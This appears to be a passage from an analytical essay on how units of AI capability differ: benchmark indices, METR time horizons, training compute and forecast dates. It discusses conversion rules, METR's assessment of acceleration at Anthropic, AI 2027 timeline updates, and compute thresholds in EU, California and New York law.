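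Small errors in the rule cause larger errors in the estimated horizon as the gain in points increases. At five points per doubling, a gain of 30 points multiplies the horizon by 64. The multiplier is about 100 at 4.5 points per doubling and about 44 at 5.5.

### Human time from AI failures

A researcher can also convert the difficulty of each task instead of a model's overall score. In *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate how long people need for a task by looking only at which AI models fail it. If this works, new benchmarks won't need METR's most expensive step, which is paying people to do the tasks.

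They started with an item-response model much like Epoch's, but applied it to single tasks rather than whole benchmarks. The model estimates the ability of each AI and the difficulty b of each task from a table of passes and fails, about half of which was filled in. Removing half of the available results barely changed the order of the tasks by difficulty. Liu and colleagues then used METR's 170 original tasks, whose human times h were known, to fit a line:

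log h = slope × b + intercept

The line explained 81% of the variation in the logarithm of human time. Each extra unit of difficulty multiplied the human time by 2.26, so the time doubled about every 0.85 units.

The line is best tested on tasks that were not used to fit it. The 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified come with rough time bands, such as 15 minutes to an hour, and the predicted times rose from band to band, as they should. Cybench, a set of cybersecurity contest problems, has an exact time for each problem, and 92.3% of the predictions were between half and twice that time. On both benchmarks, BRIDGE's predictions were better than the estimates Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 made from the task descriptions. Both models' estimates were too high on Cybench.

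The Cybench result is less impressive than it sounds. The predictions explained only 45% of the variation in human time, and Liu and colleagues had to leave out every problem that no AI had solved because they had no good way to estimate its difficulty. Those problems probably matter most for a forecast. Cybench also measures human time differently from METR, by recording how long the first team took to solve each problem in a competition.

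Using this method, Liu and colleagues found that the best models' 50% horizon had reached about two hours and was doubling about every six months. They present this as independent support for METR's trend, but it is only partly independent because METR's tasks and human times calibrate the scale. The argument for a straight line also starts from METR's finding that horizons have grown exponentially.

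BRIDGE will also give wrong estimates wherever AIs and people find different things hard. For example, AIs repeatedly failed to write simple comments in METR's code, so BRIDGE would estimate that this five-minute job takes a person a long time. The method can extend METR's relationship to new tasks of a similar kind, but it can't show when that relationship no longer holds, because it has no human times to check against.

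### From compute to task length

In 2023 Epoch AI proposed the Direct Approach, a way to estimate the length of work an AI can do from its training compute, without using any benchmark. It starts from prediction error and a hypothetical perfect judge, who reads a text one token at a time and tries to tell whether a person or a language model wrote it. If a person wrote it, each token shifts the judge's log-odds towards the right answer by an average of L − E from the scaling law, the model's avoidable error. The smaller this error is, the more the judge has to read before being sure.

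Suppose the avoidable error is 0.1 per token and the judge starts from even odds and wants odds of 99 to 1. The natural logarithm of 99 is about 4.6, so the judge needs about 46 tokens. If the developer halves the avoidable error, the judge needs about 92. In the earlier scaling-law example, halving the avoidable error took 100 times more compute, so the length of convincing text would double with every hundredfold increase in compute. Real judges are much less perceptive and need more text, so Epoch adjusted for this.

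If a model could write a whole scientific paper that nobody could distinguish from a scientist's, it could presumably do much of a scientist's work. But an AI can solve a problem without writing like a person, so the Direct Approach aims to estimate an upper limit on the compute required. It measures the length of a text, which may have little to do with the hours of work behind it.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, instead link compute to METR's time horizon directly. They wanted to know what will happen to the horizon if AI companies can't keep increasing their compute so quickly. They assume that the horizon Y depends only on effective compute, C × A, where C is training compute and A is the efficiency of the algorithms. It follows that

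growth of Y = ε × (growth of C + growth of A)

where ε is the percentage gain in the horizon from 1% more effective compute.

They then assume that better algorithms come from experiments, which also use compute. In their model, the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ/A^β, where E is now the compute spent on experiments. More experiments speed up the growth of A, but every past discovery makes the next one harder. The growth rate stays constant only if the top and bottom of this fraction grow equally fast, which happens when A grows at λ/β times the rate of E. If training and experiments take fixed shares of a total that grows at rate g, then

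growth of Y = ε × (1 + λ/β) × g

Between 2019 and 2025, both the horizon and OpenAI's total research compute grew at roughly constant rates. On these assumptions, ε must also have been constant, so the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute. If the growth rate of compute halves, a horizon that used to double every seven months will double every 14 months.

OpenAI's spending projections imply that its compute will grow at about the old rate until around 2028 and more slowly after that. With those projections, the model predicts a one-month horizon at 50% success in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. A one-month horizon at 80% success arrives seven years later than on the old trend. The delay is longer at 80% because that horizon is shorter to begin with, so more of its growth to one month has to happen after the slowdown.

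Whitfill and colleagues tested one part of the theory on two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within a family share training methods and differ mainly in compute, so the logarithm of the horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of compute. A single slope for both families explained 91% of the variation that remained after allowing for differences between models and benchmarks, or 95% after correcting for models trained with an inefficient balance of size and data. The gains seemed to level off for the largest models. The test is partly circular because many of the horizons were converted from benchmark scores.

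The most important assumption is that researchers' labour doesn't limit progress. If AI systems begin to do much of the research, algorithms could improve faster without more compute, and Whitfill and colleagues say their model excludes this possibility. They add that if human labour matters too, their result still holds as long as hiring slows along with compute.

They assumed that METR's horizons would keep doubling every seven months, but the horizons have doubled faster than that since 2024. If GPT-6 Astra's reported horizon of about a work week is right, horizons would reach one month around the end of 2027 even if they doubled only every seven months. The proportional relationship could still be correct, but the faster growth supports it only if compute growth sped up by as much.

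### Converted horizons at the office

Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's version of the capabilities index to estimate that the best models can complete tasks that take people 30 to 40 hours. Naam compares estimates like this with what AI companies report about their own work.

OpenAI described its method in September 2026. An AI agent classified whether coding agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably have needed. It excluded tasks with unclear outcomes. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. In November, OpenAI published estimates of how often agents succeed on their own. Google released a similar chart, covering a single period, with its Gemini 4 Argon model.

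We can convert OpenAI's figures into horizons with METR's formula. If we treat the two-to-four-hour tasks as 2.8 hours long and the four-to-eight-hour tasks as 5.7 hours, the results are:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| 50% horizon from the formula | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% horizon from the formula | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

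The 80% horizons are rough, since they are far below the task lengths in the data and depend on a slope drawn through two points. Still, the table gives a direct test of the five-point rule. At 16.4 points a year, OpenAI's index would have risen by about 9.6 points in these seven months, which should have doubled the horizon 1.9 times. The 50% horizon doubled about 1.4 times, which is fairly close, but the 80% horizon doubled only about 0.4 times.

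The ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons also changed. On METR's tasks, the 50% horizon is usually about five times the 80% horizon. In OpenAI's data, it was four times as long in March and eight times as long in October. A conversion rule that works for one success rate on a benchmark may therefore fail for a different success rate in the workplace.

Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned that part of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate, rather than from better agents. Such changes could also hide improvement, if researchers trust better agents with vaguer or harder requests of the same length. A shift in the kind of work would also change the average. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that between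 August and October, agents succeeded at 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analysis tasks and 43% of tasks that involved building research infrastructure.

Naam compares his 80% horizons for real work with the horizons on METR's tasks predicted from the same models' index scores. His real-work horizons are 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google. The predicted horizons are about nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times as long.

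Naam's adjustment for flawed requests and tool errors raises the OpenAI figure above what the company's data give directly, so its match with the 16 minutes in the table above is partly luck. The adjustment is reasonable, since no agent can succeed at an impossible task, but the result depends on its size. If 10% of the requests in the October data were impossible, the 80% horizon in the table would rise from 16 minutes to 26, and if 20% were impossible, it would rise to 44. He says his overall conclusions change little across the adjustments he considered.

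The comparison also mixes newcomers' times with insiders' times. Naam allows up to a factor of ten for this difference. The full factor would leave gaps of about 3.3 and 4.1, while the factors of 5 to 18 from METR's own code would leave gaps of about two to eight. The predicted horizons are also uncertain. METR had measured an 80% horizon of three to four hours for Claude Mythos Preview, so the nine-hour prediction for OpenAI's models depends on the five-point rule holding for at least another doubling.

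So Naam is right that a score of nine hours on the index doesn't mean an AI can be given nine hours of office work. His ratios of 33 and 41 are less reliable as measurements of how much benchmarks exaggerate, because they combine differences in the tasks, how time is measured and the success criteria with a conversion that may be off. The forecasters had expected some gap. Naam notes that AI 2027, a 2025 scenario of very fast progress, had said that horizons in real work could be much shorter than on METR's scale.

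### When a correlation is enough

Among primary-school children, shoe size predicts reading ability quite well because both increase with age. It is a nearly useless predictor within a class of eight-year-olds, and giving a child bigger shoes won't improve their reading.

The index, the time horizon and the compute behind the best models have all grown since 2023. Any two of them will be strongly correlated across several years, even if neither affects the other. A model's release date would also predict its time horizon fairly well, so a high R² across the whole period is weak evidence that one measure can be converted into another. Comparing models released at about the same time would be a better test, and the methods sometimes rank such models differently. When Liu and colleagues compared results, Epoch's index ranked Gemini 3 Pro first, while BRIDGE put Claude Opus 4.5 ahead.

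The evidence a conversion needs depends on its use. The five-point rule is reasonable for roughly estimating the time horizon of a model METR hasn't tested, provided that the model resembles earlier ones and its score is within their range. This use only requires that the pattern among earlier models still holds. If a developer has trained the model mainly to write software, the pattern may already have changed, and the estimate will probably be too low.

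To predict the effect of an intervention such as a compute slowdown, a forecaster has to assume that more compute causes longer time horizons, and by how much. Whitfill and colleagues at least state a causal model. Comparing large and small models from one family is the right kind of test, because it varies the compute while holding the methods nearly fixed. A line through each year's best models can't separate the effect of compute from the effects of other improvements made at the same time.

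Chaining conversions multiplies their errors. Within the Llama families, Ho and colleagues found that ten times more compute raises capability by about 0.39 units on average. By their formula for time horizons, this makes the horizon 4.2 times as long. But the gain varies between families, and the lowest and highest gains make the horizon 2.8 and 5.5 times as long. With a thousand times more compute, the same two gains make it 21 and 164 times as long, a range of almost eight to one. That range excludes any error in the horizon formula, which Ho and colleagues fitted across models from different years and which may not hold within a family.

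The Direct Approach doesn't narrow the range. In the earlier example, a hundredfold increase in compute doubled the length of text a model could write without detection, while the chain through the index multiplies the time horizon by about 17. Neither result refutes the other, because nobody has measured how length of text converts into hours of work.

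## How does the choice of unit change the answer to a forecasting question?

People who accept the same data can disagree about whether AI progress is speeding up, or when AI will match human experts, partly because they use different units.

### Steady in points, explosive in hours

On the original scale of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), GPT-4 scores 1.60, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 2.22 and GPT-5 2.65, which puts Claude 3.7 Sonnet 59% of the way from GPT-4 to GPT-5. METR's time horizons for the three models are 3.5, 60 and 214 minutes, which put Claude 3.7 Sonnet only 27% of the way.

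The two measures differ in this way because the index is roughly a logarithm of the time horizon. On its present scale, about five points go with one doubling. Suppose the best model starts with a one-hour horizon and gains 15 points a year:

| | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points gained since the start | 0 | 15 | 30 | 45 |
| Time horizon | 1 hour | 8 hours | 64 hours | 512 hours |

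The index rises by the same number of points each year, but the time horizon grows by seven hours in the first year and 448 in the third. Measured in hours, progress will always appear to be speeding up, even if the trend never changes. A more useful question is whether the trend has become steeper, meaning more points per year or a shorter doubling time. The answer should be the same whether progress is measured by the index or the time horizon, as long as the five-point rule holds.

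### A steeper trend since 2024

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* looked for a steeper trend in four measures, using data from 2023 onward. It found strong evidence of acceleration in the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, and Epoch's own index of several maths benchmarks. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others, best predicted results across these three measures. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several other upward-bending curves also fitted each measure well, so Epoch couldn't determine the growth rate precisely.

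Agreement between three measures is strong evidence only if they could have given different results, and Lewis doubts in *General capability* that they could. Lewis compares the ECI to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 need not be the same gain in intelligence as the step from 115 to 130. Benchmarks also depend on the models, since people write new benchmarks to challenge whatever models exist. Lewis therefore suggests that the same measurement artefact may explain the 2024 acceleration in both the ECI and time horizons.

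Reasoning models could produce such an artefact because they do best on problems whose answers a program can check. Benchmark designers then write harder problems of the same kind to tell the new models apart. If both the index and METR's suite fill up with these problems, measured progress speeds up even if AI's other abilities improve at the old rate.

There is some evidence for this, since METR's new tasks of January 2026 shortened the doubling time for mostly the same models. But even on the old tasks, the doubling time from 2023 onward was shorter than the long-run figure of about seven months. The nearly flat stretch in task difficulty between 2 and 30 minutes also counts against Lewis. Models crossed most of that stretch in 2023 and 2024, so METR's chart probably overstates progress in those years. Correcting it would make the later speed-up larger.

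dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a set of short posts on the forum LessWrong, raises the opposite worry. If benchmark designers keep reacting to models and developers keep reacting to benchmarks, the index may tend towards a straight line whatever the models do, which would hide an acceleration.

A cleaner test would fit the index using only benchmarks published before 2024. But the best models now score near the top of most of those, where a tiny difference in score implies a large difference in capability. Records of real work would also help, but OpenAI's first published monthly figures on its agents' success begin in January 2026, too late to show a change in 2024. The acceleration therefore looks real for tasks that a program can score, but nobody has shown it for other work.

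It may also be temporary. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about METR's January update, forecast that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute and developers could no longer expand it so cheaply.

### Twice as fast at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) instead found a further speed-up. Anthropic gave METR's researchers access to internal data from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and training compute figures, and interviewed about 15 employees.

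The main number comes from AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained AECI points 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to AP, METR wrote that Anthropic had made as much benchmark progress in the past year as in the two years before it. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

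The estimate depends partly on models that the public can't use. Anthropic's technical report on Haiku 5.5 gave a figure of 1.7, and METR later got 1.9 by including newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models whose training ended between July and October.

METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its research, though it calls this number very uncertain. Staff told METR that AI mostly assists researchers and doesn't yet do much of the research by itself. In informal polls, people using the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats these polls as very weak evidence because respondents put little effort into their answers, and because speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor.

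### What "twice as fast" assumes

"Twice as fast" is a ratio of two rates, each in index points per year. Moving the index's zero or using smaller points doesn't change the ratio. But the ratio is accurate for capability only if a point represents the same amount of capability everywhere on the scale, because the earlier rate comes from a lower part of the scale than the later one. If a point near the top represented two thirds as much capability as a point further down, the true ratio would be about 1.3, and if it represented half as much, the true ratio would be 1, meaning no acceleration.

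Anthropic's scores alone don't show whether progress sped up or the scale is stretched at the top, because the latest models are also the highest-scoring ones. Another company's progress through the same range is a rough check. dprkay puts the recent trend on Anthropic's index at about 29 points a year, which implies about 15 a year before that. OpenAI's internal index has risen by only 16.4 points a year since August 2025. If the top of the scale were stretched for everyone, OpenAI's models should also seem to have sped up sharply. OpenAI's slower rise is only weak evidence against stretching, because the two companies don't use the same set of benchmarks.

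The ratio is also very different in hours. By the five-point rule, 15 points multiply the time horizon by 8, and 29 points multiply it by about 56. A model that starts at one hour gains seven hours in a year at the old rate. If the next year runs at the new rate, it gains about 440 more, over 60 times the first year's gain. At the old rate, it would have gained 56 hours in the second year, which is still eight times the first year's gain. Progress over the same two years could therefore be reported as "60 times as fast" in hours or "twice as fast" in points.

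The ratio matters in practice because of Anthropic's safety policy. According to Naam, the company says it will soon reach a threshold at which AI doubles its pace of progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that models from mid-July had plausibly already crossed an early-warning threshold, although METR agreed with Anthropic that those models posed a low risk of catastrophe.

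### A jump or a steeper slope

The estimate of 1.9 assumes that progress changed from one steady rate to another. Part of the change may instead have been a single jump, when Anthropic built Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026.

The size of that jump depends on the index. Mythos was well above trend on Anthropic's index, but Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that outside estimates put it on the existing trend of Epoch's index. Todd guesses that the two indexes differ in how much coding and maths they contain.

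*Over eight months of progress in two* converted the jump on Anthropic's index into 2.86 doublings of the time horizon in two months, which gives Mythos a horizon of 87 hours. That is probably much too high. METR measured the model's 80% horizon at 3.1 hours, and 50% horizons are usually about five times as long, which suggests roughly 16 hours. METR's tasks can't reliably measure longer horizons, but the more than fivefold gap between the two estimates is a good reason not to apply Epoch's conversion rule to Anthropic's index.

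dprkay had an AI model redraw METR's graph with other trend lines. With a jump at Mythos, the slope afterwards is 1.63 times the earlier one. If the new slope starts ten weeks after the first version of Mythos, to allow time for researchers to put the model to use, it is 1.69 times the earlier one. A jump with no change in slope doesn't fit. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz adds that someone who looks only at public models can still argue for a jump and an unchanged rate, but that the unreleased models rule it out.

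The distinction matters for forecasts because a steeper slope keeps adding to the gains after a one-time jump has ended. Applied to a base of 15 points a year, METR's ratio gives a gain of about 29 points over the next year, and dprkay's lower slope gives about 24. By the five-point rule, the difference is slightly less than one doubling of the time horizon. dprkay suspects that the pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and only recently reached twice the old one, but acknowledges that the pattern may be noise.

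### Faster per year or faster per dollar

According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano argue that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but developers also spend money on researchers, data and experiments. dprkay notes that two of the 11 researchers METR quotes mentioned hiring, and one of them called it the biggest factor.

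This dispute is partly about units. METR asked how much progress Anthropic makes per year. A company that doubles all its research inputs and makes twice as much progress per year makes no more progress per dollar. Showing that AI is responsible would require finding more progress from the same inputs. METR's figure of 80% is a judgment about this, and METR accepts that other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. Naam says the economists' analysis leaves open how much of the gain came from AI. The doubling therefore has better support than any explanation of it.

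The estimated acceleration also depends on the starting point. Naam thinks much of Anthropic's publicly visible acceleration came from catching up with its competitors. METR acknowledges that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would inflate the ratio. If a more typical rate for those years had been 20 points a year instead of 15, the recent rate of 29 would be only about 1.5 times as fast.

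Outsiders can't settle these questions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that many of METR's conclusions match his own. He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but says publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to achieve it, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks. Naam calls the redactions irresponsible and says Anthropic should match the detail OpenAI has published.

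McCandlish's reason for the secrecy is plausible, but Anthropic calculates its index partly from internal benchmarks, so nobody outside the company can check whether a one-point gain represents the same improvement near the top of the index as it does lower down. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the disagreement.

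### Behind schedule and going faster

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the AI 2027 scenario, has compared the scenario with reality in two units and got opposite answers. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that numerical measures of progress had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure that new data had raised to about 75% by July 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that reality was five months ahead of the scenario.

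The February comparison tracked how quickly various measures had moved towards their predicted values, while the November one estimated how much AI now speeds up AI research. If the pace of research has risen by 90% and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone makes research about 1.7 times as fast, a level that the scenario reached only later. Both results can be correct, because the measures can lag behind their predicted values even while AI speeds up research more than the scenario predicted for that date.

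METR's report surprised the group. In August, even the group's most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress by 1.7 times by November.

### 2027 or 2050?

The group then brought its forecasts forward. Lifland's median date for a "Superhuman AI Researcher" moved from about 2030 to 2027, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time*. The term refers roughly to the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. All the forecasters in the group now think such a researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows progress much. In the spring, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel had given 2050 as the date for artificial general intelligence (AGI).

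The forecasts are about different events. The institute's AGI has to outperform strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, while a superhuman researcher only has to do AI research. The AI Futures Project also forecasts "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", which is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and therefore much closer to the institute's AGI. Its forecasters give Top-Expert-Dominating AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Their dates for it are close to their dates for a superhuman researcher because they expect automated researchers to develop the remaining capabilities quickly. Someone who doubts this could expect a superhuman researcher in 2027 and AGI decades later.

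Both published dates also leave out some of the cases in which AI arrives late or never. The institute's date is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, and the AI Futures dates are conditional on there being no substantial deliberate slowdown.

The forecasts are easier to compare as probabilities. The institute's experts gave about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, without assuming that AGI will ever arrive. The AI Futures Project gives a similar chance, 35% to 65%, of a comparable system before 2028, though accounting for a possible slowdown would lower this somewhat. Even after allowing for differences in the event forecast and the conditions assumed, the forecasts are about two decades apart.

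The AI Futures Project also tested how far the date of a superhuman researcher depends on the quantity it extrapolates:

| What the forecasters extended or modelled | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI's "research taste" (how well it chooses and plans research), in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
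| Research speed-up gained per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| How much staff say AI speeds up their work, growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| The group's full model, restricted to runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

The dates span about a year and a half, which is a long time for a company planning its safety work but a small part of the gap between these dates and those of the institute's experts. The dates are also closer together than independent methods would produce, because several of the methods rely on Anthropic's recent data or on METR's reading of it. Lifland and colleagues say they published quickly and may have made modelling errors, although they doubt that any would overturn the main conclusions.

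The group had relied more on time horizons earlier in the year. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) forecasts the arrival of an "Automated Coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo lowered the 80% time horizon he thought this would require from three years to one, and shortened his estimate of its doubling time from 5.5 months to four.

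Starting from the 1.5-hour horizon METR had measured by then, three working years is about 12 doublings away and one working year is about 10.4. Without further acceleration, lowering the requirement to one working year and shortening the doubling time to four months together move the date from five and a half years away to three and a half. The lower requirement accounts for about six months of that change. Kokotajlo's median was earlier still, in mid-2028, partly because automation speeds up progress in the group's model.

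By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, called this use of time horizons seriously flawed. They didn't know which horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They added two other quantities to extrapolate, AI companies' revenue and the speed-up that AI gives software engineers, and preferred the speed-up.

Timing explains some of the remaining gap with the institute's panel, which answered in April and May, six months before METR's report. Its experts may have changed their dates since. But they already disagreed with the AI Futures Project about how fast AI will improve, even when both used the same unit. The experts gave an even chance that METR's 80% time horizon would reach eight hours by 2030. Kokotajlo's four-month doubling time, applied to the 1.5 hours METR had measured when the survey opened, gives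 early 2027. METR's measurements can settle this disagreement within a few years.

People disagree more about what happens after AI does well on such tests, and that disagreement is harder to settle. It depends on whether skill at well-specified tasks carries over to messy work, and on how much faster research goes once AI does most of it. People who expect fast progress disagree much less with each other. Mowshowitz thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is less than 50% likely, "but not so far under 50%".

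### Which measures are incommensurable?

It is tempting to call forecasts like these incommensurable and leave it there, but the word covers several different problems.

Some measures differ only by a conversion, so switching between them doesn't change the forecast. A doubling time of four months is the same as eightfold growth each year, and a 75% chance is the same as odds of 3 to 1.

With other measures, people are trying to measure the same thing but don't know how to convert one measure into another. For example, METR times contractors, while OpenAI's task lengths may reflect people who know the company's code. Epoch's and Anthropic's indexes have the same problem, and so do index points and time horizons if both reflect a single underlying ability. Researchers could estimate the conversion by timing both groups of people on the same tasks, or by scoring the same models on both indexes.

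A FLOP count, a time horizon and a panel's median date measure different things, so there is no fixed rate for converting one into another. Training compute can still predict a time horizon, just as a child's age predicts their weight fairly well, but the relationship can change. It did when GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 with less training compute.

Strictly speaking, two measures are incommensurable only if they measure different things. If they diverge, both can be right, and more data won't show which one to use, because that depends on what the forecaster wants to know. The 2027 and 2050 forecasts don't have this problem, since both give dates for events that people can describe and compare.

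### Comparing two forecasts

Before deciding that two forecasters disagree about AI, one can go through four steps:

1. Make sure that both forecasts are about the same event, and that the same evidence would show it has happened.
2. Give them the same conditions, or remove a condition by estimating how likely it is to hold and what would happen if it didn't.
3. Compare the same quantile, such as one median with the other, or compare the probabilities for a single date.
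4. If the units differ, convert one forecast and state the likely error of the conversion.

For example, suppose two people forecast the best AI at the end of 2027, and both assume no major slowdown. One gives a median 50% time horizon of 400 hours, and the other gives a median ECI score of 185. GPT-5 has a score of 150 and a time horizon of 214 minutes, so the second forecast is 35 points above GPT-5. If the time horizon doubles every five points, it would double seven times, to about 460 hours. It would reach about 290 hours if a doubling takes 5.5 points, and about 780 hours if it takes 4.5.

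The first person's 400 hours falls inside that range, so the two forecasts are compatible. If the first person had said 3,000 hours, the forecasts could agree only if a doubling took about 3.6 points, well below either published estimate. The two people would then probably disagree about AI itself, unless the five-point rule stops holding at such long horizons.

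## Which unit suits which decision?

A forecaster who doubts a unit can wait for better data, but governments and companies often have to choose one and act on it. They need a unit that they can know in advance, that is easy to check and hard to game, and that is closely tied to the outcome they care about. These requirements often conflict. For example, governments want to reduce road deaths, but they limit speed because drivers can read a speedometer and police can measure a passing car. No unit of AI capability does well on every requirement, so the choice depends on which mistakes the people deciding can tolerate.

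### Why laws count operations

A law on powerful AI models has to define which models it covers. A time horizon would make a poor definition because nobody knows it until the model is trained and tested. Developers estimate training compute before a run to plan their budgets, as Heim and Koessler point out in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), and a company that rents out the chips can confirm the figure without seeing the model's design or data. Compute is also harder to game than a test score. To avoid regulation, a developer could lower a model's score on one benchmark without making the model much less capable, but training the same design with less compute makes the model worse.

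California and New York set their thresholds ten times higher than the European Union does:

| Law | Models covered | Companies with the most duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over 10^25 operations | Any developer of such a model |
| California's SB 53 | Over 10^26 operations | Revenue over $500 million a year |
| New York's RAISE Act, original version | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million of compute | Over $5 million of compute on one model and $100 million in total |
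| RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | Over 10^26 operations | Revenue over $500 million a year |

The 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example, at 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, would fall just below the European threshold. The EU presumes that a model above the threshold poses "systemic risk", and its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The law firm Fenwick notes in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* that the EU can also classify models by benchmarks and other indicators, so a model below the threshold may still be subject to these requirements.

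Lawmakers also had to decide which compute counts. The EU act's introductory text includes pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, and New York's amended act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same wording. The New York State Senate's original bill also covered any model distilled from a covered one. The definition in its amended bill has no such clause, so a small model that imitates a very large one may now fall outside it.

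New York first identified large developers by their spending on compute, then switched to California's revenue test, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Revenue is easy to check from a company's accounts, but it measures the size of the business rather than the capability of its models. A new company with billions of dollars in investment but few customers could train the world's most capable model and avoid the heaviest duties for at least a year. It would still have to publish a report on the model and tell the state about serious incidents.

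### A first filter

Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude guide to risk. Compute correlates with prediction error, prediction error with capability, and capability with risk, but none of these links is perfect. If each link had a correlation of 0.8 and nothing else connected compute to risk, the correlation between compute and risk would be about 0.51, and compute would account for about a quarter of the variation in risk.

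They therefore recommend compute only as a first filter. When a model crosses the threshold, the regulator should be notified and the model tested, and the safeguards required of the developer should depend on the test results. The EU already regulates online platforms in a similar way. A platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the risks it poses to society, although user numbers don't measure those risks.

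Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, was more critical. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she called current thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and she thought people overestimate how well they can predict which abilities will appear at which scale. Heim and Koessler replied that she had overlooked what thresholds are for and how existing laws use them.

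Both sides agree that compute is a crude guide, but they disagree about what happens when it is wrong. The developer of a harmless model that crosses the threshold has to do some extra testing and paperwork, whereas a dangerous model that stays below it might never be examined. Hooker's objection is therefore serious even when compute is used only as a first filter.

In 2024, no deployed model met the threshold of 10^26 operations in President Biden's executive order on AI, and Hooker took this as a sign that the rule rested on beliefs about future models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California and New York adopted the same threshold, and the largest training runs have probably now passed it.

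Heim and Koessler's advice that laws should count only pre-training compute is outdated. They reasoned that fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute and that many companies fine-tune the same model repeatedly. They also expected any weakening of the link between compute and risk to be gradual. But reasoning models appeared within months, and developers soon expanded post-training enormously for them, so California and New York were right to count post-training compute too.

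*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists distillation, low-compute fine-tuning and extra compute used to answer questions among the remaining gaps. All of these add little or nothing to a model's total training compute.

It isn't clear whether a compute threshold should fall over time because training methods improve or rise because chips get cheaper. Heim and Koessler estimated that 10^26 operations cost about $70 million and that the price halves every 2.1 years. At that rate, the same run would cost $18 million after about four years, which many more companies could afford. The revenue test lets lawmakers lower the compute threshold without putting the heaviest duties on small companies.

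Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy paper that draws on Hooker's essay, recommends thresholds that change over time. California's law provides for such changes. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, considering whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Hooker's doubts about fixed thresholds were well founded, but compute is still hard to replace on those criteria. Effective compute would need an agreed rate for converting algorithmic improvements into compute, and none exists.

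### Thresholds in safety policies

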